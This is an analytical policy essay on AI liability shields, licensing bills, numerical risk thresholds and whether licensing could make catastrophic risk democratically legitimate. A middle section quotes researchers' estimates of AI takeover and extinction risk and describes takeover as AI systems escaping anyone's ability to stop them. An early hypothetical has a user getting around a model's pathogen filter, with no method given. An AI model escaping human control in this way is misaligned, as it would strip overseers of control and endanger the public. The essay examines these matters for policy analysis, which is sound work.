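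The right to sue also depends on how thorough the official review was. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that had reached the market by a quicker route. The FDA had checked only that the part resembled an existing device, and such reviews took about 20 hours on average.

People who want an "FDA for AI" should specify whether they mean the agency's rules for drugs or for devices. An AI license modeled on drug approval would leave most injury suits in place, while one modeled on device approval could end them, especially if a developer needed permission to change anything. Congress could reduce that risk by letting licensed developers add safeguards without prior approval.

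Congress can take safety regulation away from the states without abolishing lawsuits, as it did with nuclear power. Federal officials license nuclear facilities, and states may not set their own radiation safety rules. Yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar a state-law award of $10 million in punitive damages over the plutonium contamination of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker.

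### An approved model and 60 deaths

Suppose an agency approves a model after the developer adds a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. A man gets around the filter, and the model materially contributes to an attack that kills 60 people. Their families sue for $10 million per death, or $600 million in all. They argue that the company should also have monitored accounts for suspicious patterns of questions. Monitoring would have cost $2 million, and leaving it out created a 1% chance of such an attack.

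If approval is irrelevant in court, the jury decides whether a careful company would have monitored its users. The families could still lose, because they must show that monitoring would probably have caught the man, and the company will argue that he alone is to blame. This example assumes the families have a 70% chance of winning.

If approval counts as evidence, the jury also hears that government experts examined the model and did not ask for monitoring. This should matter a lot if the experts considered monitoring and rejected it, but little if nobody thought of it. Suppose this lowers the families' chance of winning to 50%.

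If approval bars the claim, the judge dismisses the case and the families get nothing from the developer, however careless it was. They could try to sue the attacker, who is unlikely to be able to pay $600 million.

| Effect of approval | Families' chance of winning | Expected damages if the company skips monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 70% | 1% × 70% × $600 million = $4.2 million |
| Evidence of care | 50% | 1% × 50% × $600 million = $3 million |
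| Bars the claim | 0% | $0 |

A company that cared only about money would buy the $2 million monitoring safeguard under the first two rules and skip it under the third. Yet the safeguard is worth buying by Learned Hand's formula, because it prevents an expected loss of $6 million. Real companies also fear for their reputations, and their staff do not want to kill anyone, so immunity would have a smaller effect in practice than in this example. But a bar on suits would still remove the usual financial reason to fix a danger that the agency overlooked.

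The three rules also differ in who makes the final decision. A jury can disagree with the agency after seeing what happened if approval is only evidence, but if approval bars the claim, the agency's judgment of acceptable risk also binds the families, who bear the losses if it was wrong.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered barring claims but ended up treating approval as evidence. In 2025 State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, and McNerney's office said that developers who obtained it "would be eligible for certain legal protections".

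The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's protection for developers of certified AI models as "near total immunity". In a suit over injury or property damage, a developer could have escaped liability by showing that the model had a valid certificate when the injury happened. The defense excluded only intentional misconduct. It also covered companies that used the model. In the committee's example, a fleet operator notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, sends the cars out anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the operator or the developer.

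The committee feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards, and that companies would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could accuse them of intentional harm. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. AI academics and civil society experts who supported the bill replied that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency. That is a good reason to use private experts, but it does not justify denying victims their claims when those experts make a mistake.

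Trial lawyers opposed the shield. The state Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet also opposed the bill, although many of their members might have used the protection. They objected to its vague criteria and to the industry's small role in setting standards. A company could already show a jury that it had followed good standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out, so the shield would matter most when the standards were bad.

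McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Plaintiffs could rebut the presumption with evidence. The families in the invented case might have done so by showing how cheap monitoring was.

The law that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 doesn't include even the presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit's compliance with a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating auditors, and must announce that publishing them does not endorse any model. The final Senate vote was 37 to 0, so the bill became much less controversial once it stopped taking anything away from victims. But certification is still voluntary and has lost its main reward, so developers may now see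 little reason to take part.

### Immunity without approval

The federal RISE Act would grant AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure, without any official examining the product. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* on June 12, 2025. The immunity would cover errors by an AI product that a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor or engineer, uses in serving a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card (a description of the product's training data, tests and limitations) and the instructions that shape the product's behavior, and tell professionals about known failures. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or willfully, or if harm resulted because it failed to update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new flaw. The immunity would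 override claims under state law.

The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. The bill's immunity extends to claims by people who are not the professional's clients, though the case for it is stronger when, for example, a doctor can check a dose that a chatbot suggests. If a bridge falls because an engineer relied on an AI product's faulty calculation, drivers who never hired the engineer could sue the engineer but not a merely careless developer. The engineer's insurance may cover far less of their losses than the developer could pay.

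The bill would not apply to the hypothetical attack, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

Under Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by certain crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

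The threshold has a bizarre effect, because it protects only the developers that do the most damage. In the invented case, 60 deaths fall short of a critical harm, so the families could sue. If the same attack also seriously injured 40 survivors, the total would reach 100 and every victim would lose the claim for carelessness. A careless developer would therefore owe $600 million for 60 deaths but nothing for 100. The threshold may exist because legislators who limit liability usually worry that one huge judgment will destroy a useful company.

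The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol had to describe the developer's risk thresholds, but the bill did not set any, and a company could have dropped the protocol the day after release without losing the shield. A developer with a similar protocol could instead have qualified by letting a federal agency test its models, whatever the tests found. Under another clause, a developer could have qualified by complying with a similar law in a different state. Complying with California's SB 53 could therefore arguably have given a developer a defense in Illinois, even though SB 53 provides none in California.

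SB 3444 would have ratified developers' decisions more completely than any other AI bill. A company would have chosen how much danger to accept without any official reviewing the choice, and people injured through its carelessness would have had no legal claim against it.

*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), citing Wired, reports that OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane later said that the blanket support had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield, according to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. But the bill seems to have contained little else to support, because its protocols and reports were conditions for getting the shield, and a company that did not want the shield could ignore them.

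Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it did not. It missed its last committee deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted S.B. 315, which OpenAI endorsed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), it is the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

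### Bills that keep or widen the right to sue

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted lawsuits to work alongside their proposed license. Their framework would have let victims sue when AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm that courts recognize. It would also have clarified that AI companies cannot use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. The framework did not specify how much weight a license should have in court, so a license would probably have counted as evidence that the company had acted with care.

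SB 53 expressly preserves other duties and remedies. The FRONTIER Act's effect on them is slightly less certain. It leaves general state laws in place, which would normally include negligence law, but a developer might cite *Riegel* to argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public amounts to a state disclosure rule, which the act would displace. A claim that the developer should have added a safeguard would be harder to block, and *Wyeth* would help the plaintiffs, because a developer can always be more careful than its auditor demands.

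The verifiers' reports required by the U.S. Congress's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) could also help either side in court. A developer could show a jury a favorable report. But if the report had recommended monitoring and the company had ignored the advice, the families would have strong evidence of carelessness. The July bill does not clearly require developers to follow such advice, so the threat of a suit might persuade them more than the bill's own penalties would.

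The Trump administration also favors liability, mainly as a substitute for new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide the blame between the company that built an agent and the customer who gave it instructions. If the government relies on lawsuits without clarifying the law, the first victims will bear the legal costs of establishing what the rules are.

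Several proposals would settle some of these questions in victims' favor:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
- The Hawley–Murphy bill of October 2026 would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under criminal as well as civil law, as Graham reported.
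- The CLAIM Act, which Trahan released as a discussion draft on October 7, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, goes furthest. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause, without proof of a defect, and they could not use the model's having acted on its own as a defense. If the hypothetical attack counted as catastrophic, the families would not need to argue about monitoring. The agency's approval would hardly matter, because the dispute would be over what the model caused, not how careful the company had been.

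Democrats were preparing liability legislation for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarized a Reuters report.

### Should approval protect a developer?

Developers reasonably complain that, under ordinary liability, a company can spend months satisfying government experts and still lose to a jury that judges the same decision years later, knowing how badly it turned out. That uncertainty may discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones. Protection from lawsuits can also persuade companies to join a voluntary scheme, which was the original idea of SB 813. Scalia's point about unseen beneficiaries applies to AI too, since nobody in the courtroom speaks for the patients a model helped diagnose.

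The complaint does not justify immunity. An agency approves a model based on what it knows at the time, while the company keeps learning about the model for as long as people use it. Suits also let victims demand internal documents, which matters when the government's information is secret or comes mostly from the developer. A company needs no incentive to get a license that the law already requires. If the scheme is voluntary, a presumption of due care rewards companies for joining but restricts victims less than immunity does, because victims can still win when they can show real carelessness.

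A complete bar would be easier to defend if the agency's review were as demanding as the one in *Riegel* and victims had another source of compensation. The nuclear industry has roughly this arrangement. Since 1957 the Price–Anderson Act has capped the industry's total liability for a single accident, now at about $16 billion. In return, operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common pool, and after a serious accident they give up most of their defenses. The RISE Act and SB 3444 offered developers protection without requiring them to set aside money for the people they might injure.

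Even an unrestricted right to sue could not adequately deter or compensate for the largest disasters. An epidemic that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of loss at $10 million a death. A developer worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of that before going bankrupt, so the threat of damages would give its shareholders a financial reason to consider only about a twentieth of the loss. The dead would receive nothing, and if a disaster destroyed the government or killed everyone, there would be no court to hear the claim. Gabriel Weil has proposed that juries award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money and there were people to compensate.

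## How much risk the laws would allow, and who sets the level

Legal damages cannot deter or repair the largest disasters, so a limit on their risk has to apply before anyone gets hurt. A legislature that wants such a limit has to set a severity threshold, which specifies how bad an outcome must be before the law covers it, and a probability limit, which specifies how likely that outcome is allowed to be. SB 53, for example, sets a severity threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

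| Proposal | How bad the outcome must be | How likely it may be | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | Not "unreasonable" | The developer, then perhaps a court |
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No limit | The developer |
| S. 5616 | No minimum | Not "insufficiently mitigated" | An under secretary of commerce |
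| Center for AI Policy's draft | Major security risks | Low enough for a passing score | A new agency |
| S. 2938 | No minimum | No limit | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Benefits must outweigh the risk | The developer's verifier |

None of these proposals contains a probability limit. SB 53's figure of 50 is a severity threshold, and it only determines which dangers a developer has to write about. Suppose that each year a coding model has a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to a cyberattack that kills 40 people, and a biology model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 1,000. On average, the coding model would kill four people a year and the biology model one person every ten years. Yet only the biology model's danger is severe enough for SB 53 to cover, and only if a court considers a 1 in 10,000 chance "material".

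Congress has also used words rather than numbers. When senators discussed a duty of care in September 2026, Reuters could not determine which precautions would count as "reasonable" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Jurors can apply that word reasonably well to car accidents because they know what driving is like, but few people have any feel for the difference between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of an epidemic.

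### What one chance in 10,000 would mean

Other industries do have numerical limits, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

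Suppose an AI law let each licensed developer run a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of killing everyone. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the expected number of deaths from one developer would be:

0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000 a year

That is roughly two-thirds of the world's yearly road deaths. "Expected" here means an average over many imagined years, where everybody would die in one year out of 10,000 and nobody would die in the rest.

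Each person's own risk from this developer would be 1 in 10,000 a year, the threshold at which UK regulators call the risk from a nuclear plant unacceptable. The aviation limit is stricter. A plane that flew nonstop for a year at that limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of a catastrophic failure. This hypothetical law would therefore allow a risk to everyone alive about 11 times higher than the one regulators allow for a few hundred passengers.

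A country would probably license several developers. If ten of them each ran this risk for ten years, there would be 100 developer-years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

This assumes that every developer runs exactly the permitted risk, that the risk stays the same each year, and that developers' failures are independent of one another. It also leaves out unlicensed and foreign developers.

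If a flaw in a common safety method meant that all ten developers always failed together, there would be ten chances of disaster instead of 100, and the ten-year probability would fall to about 0.1%. For disasters that leave survivors, the average number of deaths would stay the same, but ten disasters would happen at once and overwhelm hospitals.

A shared error in measuring the risk is much more worrying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agency's tests have a blind spot and that each developer's true yearly risk is 1 in 100. The chance of catastrophe over ten years becomes:

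0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 63% ≈ 7%

Almost nine-tenths of that danger comes from the possibility that the agency is wrong, so a strict limit is worth little without good tests.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each developer or to the whole industry. With a separate limit for each developer, the total risk to the public would grow with every license. To hold the whole industry to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a legislature would have to limit ten equal developers to about 1 in 100,000 each. Every new license would then use up part of the industry's limit, and the agency might have to turn away a careful newcomer because older companies had already used all of it. That would strengthen Lee's complaint that licensing protects incumbents.

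### What developers and researchers think the chance is

On September 17, 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). A year later, his company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing for a share sale (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

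Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quoted Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

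Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, gave the most alarming short-term figure. He began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, in an interview, he described the takeover risk as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

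These estimates partly concern different outcomes. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years. Christiano was talking about a takeover, meaning that AI systems would "call the shots" and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could leave survivors. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include either outcome, as well as others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for extinction and Musk's of up to 20%.

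People who agree on the question can still reach very different answers, because there are no past takeovers to count. A forecaster has to guess whether superintelligence will arrive soon, whether it will turn against people, and whether people will fail to stop it. A forecaster who gives each step a 50% chance gets a 12.5% chance of disaster, while one who gives each step 80% gets 51%, even though their views might not sound very different in conversation.

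The people who publish such numbers are also not a representative sample of experts. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has less reason to calculate it, and NVIDIA's Dally had dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale, and according to Axios some people saw it as fear marketing. The post seems unlikely to help sell shares, but the suspicion is a reason to want estimates from people without a stake in the company.

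Even so, the estimates are far above any limit regulators accept elsewhere. The ten hypothetical developers would together run about a 1% chance of killing everyone over ten years, and Hubinger's estimate of that risk over the same period is more than ten times higher. Even if he overestimates the danger tenfold, each person would still face about ten times the yearly risk that UK regulators call unacceptable from one nuclear plant.

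But his estimate covers all AI, including systems that do not exist yet. An agency deciding whether to license a model would need to know how much risk that model adds, which could be very little.

### Why an agency could not check a numerical limit

An agency could not verify such a small probability from experience alone. To show with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take 3,000 years with ten developers.

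Aviation regulators do not wait for crashes either. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often the whole plane will. The equivalent for AI is a risk model, which traces the steps from what a system can do to the harm that follows. In the hypothetical virus test, the filtered model raised the share of novices who could plan a dangerous virus by 3 in 100. A simple risk model would be:

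yearly chance of an epidemic ≈ number of people who try × 0.03 × chance that a workable plan leads to an epidemic

Testers can measure the 0.03. Suppose experts estimate that between 10 and 1,000 people a year would try, and that a workable plan has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an epidemic. The calculated risk then ranges from 3 in a million to 3 in 100. A limit of 1 in 10,000 falls within that range, so the agency could not tell whether the model complied. A developer that chose its own experts could easily find some who gave low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that numerical limits may encourage artificially low ones.

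In 2024 Koessler and colleagues called estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". Models have since advanced much faster than the methods for judging their danger. In his interview with Patel, Christiano said risk assessment was probably not mature enough to detect when things start going wrong.

The 2024 paper recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using a risk model to find the capability at which a system would exceed that level. Testers would check only the capability. In the virus example, the rule might be that no more than 10 in 100 novices succeed. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures to require. Fixing the acceptable risk early also makes it harder for a company to rationalize a higher level when a profitable model is ready.

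A capability limit is far easier to enforce, but it is only as reliable as the risk model behind it. The same limit of 10 in 100 could correspond to a tiny risk or a very large one, depending on how many people try and how often they succeed. The paper therefore recommends that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them. Some questions also remain that no test can answer, such as how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms and how much a company should have to spend on safety.

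Until risk measurement improves, most licensing decisions would depend on who bears the burden of proof, as they would have under the two 2024 drafts. Probably no developer could prove that its yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000, so requiring that proof for a license would in effect impose a moratorium.

### The European code's answer

In the European Union, companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves and have to justify it. In 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but may express the result in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

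The company then defines measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains how those tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

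This is more demanding than SB 53, which requires a company to describe its thresholds but not to show that they make the risk acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own risk tolerance but must do so in advance, which is supposed to stop them from adjusting it just before a release. This gives some protection, but a company can still revise its framework as long as it records how and why. The AI Office receives the new version within five business days.

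A company that tolerated a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic could therefore comply with the code as fully as one that tolerated 1 in a million, if it could defend its reasoning. The AI Office might object, and the AI Act gives the Commission some power to restrict dangerous models. But if officials accept the company's reasoning without setting a limit of their own, they are approving a level of risk that the company chose.

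### Should an agency or Congress choose?

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The statute required the Labor Secretary to protect every worker's health "to the extent feasible". OSHA assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe, so it chose the lowest limit that industry could achieve and afford.

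The new limit required about $266 million of investment. An industry witness calculated that keeping the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of at most 1 in 90,000 for each worker, about a ninth of the risk to each person from one developer under the invented AI law.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down OSHA's benzene rule, though they did not agree on why. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count as significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing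 gasoline vapor might well. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

The decision interpreted one workplace statute, so it would not bind an AI agency directly. But if Congress wrote an equally vague AI law, judges might well demand a similar finding. Hubinger's 10% estimate is far above one in a thousand, but one researcher's personal estimate is weak evidence that a particular model poses a significant risk. The plurality's examples concern the risk to one person. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is negligible for each individual, yet it amounts to about eight expected deaths. An AI statute should specify whether the number of people exposed affects what counts as a significant risk.

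Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that nobody could yet measure the risk from low levels of benzene. He argued that requiring proof of a significant risk would leave workers to bear the uncertainty and could make the government powerless to protect them. His objection applies even more strongly to AI, because scientists had leukemia cases to count, whereas an AI catastrophe could happen with no earlier cases to study. Congress can avoid the problem by putting the burden of proof on the company, as it does for new drugs. The plurality acknowledged that Congress had done this for some toxic substances.

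Justice William Rehnquist voted with the majority for a different reason. He thought the statute gave the Secretary no guidance on where to draw the line between safety and cost, and that Congress had written "feasible" to avoid a divisive choice. He called Congress "the governmental body best suited and most obligated to make the choice". In his view, an agency could fill in technical details, but only elected representatives could decide whether to disregard possible future deaths because preventing them costs too much.

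No other justice joined his opinion. In the U.S. Supreme Court's cotton dust decision a year later, the majority held that Congress had in fact made the choice, because the word "feasible" put workers' health above every consideration except whether industry could achieve the protection. A court could probably also uphold an AI law that used a word like "reasonable".

Rehnquist's argument is still a good guide to writing a better law, whether or not courts accept it. "Unreasonable" and "insufficiently mitigated" leave an official or a judge to decide how many deaths to risk, and the legislators who voted for those words may not have agreed on an answer. Koessler and colleagues similarly think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits on risk, although agency officials answer less directly to voters than members of Congress do.

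Congress could choose the outcomes to prevent, set a yearly limit on risk for the whole industry, and decide who must prove compliance. The agency could then turn that limit into tests, revise them as the science improves, and report how uncertain its estimates are. The usual objection is that Congress lacks the expertise and changes its laws too slowly. That is a strong argument against putting a virology test in a statute, but deciding how much danger the public should bear doesn't require expertise in virology.

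Members might not want to set a numerical limit, and voting for a "reasonable" level of risk would let them avoid defending one. A member who voted for 1 in 10,000 would have to defend 820,000 expected deaths a year, while one who voted for 1 in a billion might have to explain why no American company could release a frontier model.

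## Whether a license would make the risk democratically legitimate

Even if Congress set a numerical limit on risk and an agency licensed only the models that met it, some people would still face a danger they had opposed, and most of those in danger would never have had a vote. Philosophers have long debated when a government may impose risks in this way, mostly with factories, roads and vaccines in mind. Their work suggests that a license could make some catastrophic risks legitimate, provided that elected representatives set the limit and officials are free to refuse a license, though both conditions are hard to meet.

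### The case for a license

Nobody can ask 8.2 billion people for permission. If each of them had a veto, one objector could stop any model, dam or airport. Some people would also die of diseases that a blocked model might have helped to cure. Someone therefore has to decide for everyone, and the developer will do so if a public body doesn't.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that an elected legislature should usually have the final word. Even people who argue honestly disagree about what justice requires, and each person's judgment leans toward what they know and what benefits them. Giving everyone an equal say settles the disagreement and lets people see that the law treats them as equals. Someone who ignores the result because they feel sure they are right puts their own judgment above everyone else's. In the case of AI, this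 criticism applies more to developers than to worried bystanders, because developers act on a private judgment about other people's safety.

Legislatures already authorize risks to people's lives. Roughly 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and lawmakers who set speed limits know that lower ones would save some of them. Few people think lawmakers need each pedestrian's consent to set those limits.

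A license also makes developers justify their systems before release. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose that a high-risk AI system should be unlawful until its provider shows that it meets certain standards. A public authority would judge the provider's written justification before the system went on sale, and outsiders could read the justification or a summary of it. In their view, this would let citizens "democratically shape technology's scope and proper use". They also give a practical reason for deciding early. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users already depended on it and suffered distress. By then, the authority could hurt people either by blocking the chatbot or by leaving it available.

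Malgieri and Pasquale wrote mainly about harms such as discrimination and manipulation. A model could do well on most of their standards (security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability) and still help someone make a virus. The duty to justify a product in advance carries over to catastrophic risk, but somebody still has to decide what justification is good enough.

At its best, a licensing law would come from a legislature in which everyone has equal representation. The legislature would set a limit on the risk before any company applied, the company would have to show that it met the limit, and the public could read its reasons. A person who died anyway would have had as much control over the danger as any other citizen, which is about as much as anyone can reasonably demand.

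### When Congress passes the decision on

Congress could also vote for a license but avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable, by telling an agency to approve models with "reasonable" risks. Justice Rehnquist criticized the benzene statute for leaving this kind of decision to an agency. One answer to his criticism is to set a limit on the risk in the law itself.

Henry Richardson doubts that clearer statutes can solve the whole problem. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), he argues that statutes usually contain several vague, conflicting goals, so officials cannot apply them without partly deciding what the goals are. He therefore rejects the common view that legislators choose the goals and officials merely find the means. An agency told to protect the public and promote innovation would have to decide how much danger a medical breakthrough is worth, which it could not determine from virology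 tests. If officials settle such questions by themselves, citizens live under the arbitrary power of people they did not elect.

Richardson would keep the agencies and open their reasoning to the public. American agencies must already publish most proposed rules, invite comments and respond to the important ones, but companies write many of the comments that influence the rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies tended to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. None of those rules concerned AI, but very few of the people at risk from an epidemic would take an interest in a proposed rubric for biological-weapons tests, while every frontier developer's lawyers would.

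This objection succeeds against a license whose statute sets no limit on risk, because voters could not tell what their representatives had chosen. It is much weaker if Congress has voted on a numerical limit. Officials would still have to make some value judgments, such as how cautious to be when two tests disagree, but they would make them within a limit that voters could blame their representatives for.

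### What a majority may impose

Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority if it takes away a minority's vote or basic rights, because it then denies the equality that gave it authority. A majority that exposes people to a risk of death could arguably lose its authority for the same reason.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others. Ordinary life would stop if this right had no exceptions, so Hansson allows exposure to risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to travel. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows, because it closes off safe options. He compares it to laying traps in someone's path. On this view, a developer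 that ran a serious risk of causing an epidemic would have deprived the public of safe options even if no epidemic occurred.

Johann Frick is more permissive in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), where he judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. He imagines a million children facing a fatal virus. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but it may be the better bet for every child, and Frick thinks choosing it is permissible.

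Suppose AI-assisted medicine lowered a person's yearly risk of death by 2 in 10,000, while the licensed developers together added a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone with a good hospital nearby would be safer overall and would have little to complain about on Frick's test. Someone in a village without a clinic might bear the added risk and get nothing for it. That person would have a complaint on both Hansson's view and Frick's, which sharing the benefits might resolve but winning a vote in Congress would not.

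Frick's test also treats a 1 in 10,000 annual chance that everyone dies the same as scattered accidents that kill 820,000 people a year, because each individual's risk is the same. But civilization would survive the accidents, and a legislature should care about that difference.

Supporters of a license can reply that a majority would not be imposing catastrophic risk on a minority, because legislators, AI executives and their children would bear it too. That makes it fairer than putting a toxic waste dump in a poor district. This reply is good for the very worst disasters but weaker for a cyberattack on hospitals, which would mostly kill people who were already sick, while most of the profit from the AI went to the developers' shareholders.

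People also accept losing a vote more easily when they might win the next one and reverse the policy. Nobody can reverse an extinction, so there is a good argument for requiring more than a bare majority to permit a risk of it. But a supermajority rule protects the public only if the dangerous activity is illegal by default. Developers may currently release models unless a law stops them, so the Senate's 60-vote rule lets 41 senators keep a dangerous activity legal.

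### People with no vote

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. If Congress let one developer run a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of killing everyone, roughly 785,000 of the 820,000 expected deaths a year would be abroad.

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that if everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, then nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. No such electorate exists, so Goodin looked at substitutes, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. Compensation works badly for disasters that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to compensate, so the remaining option is to limit the risk itself.

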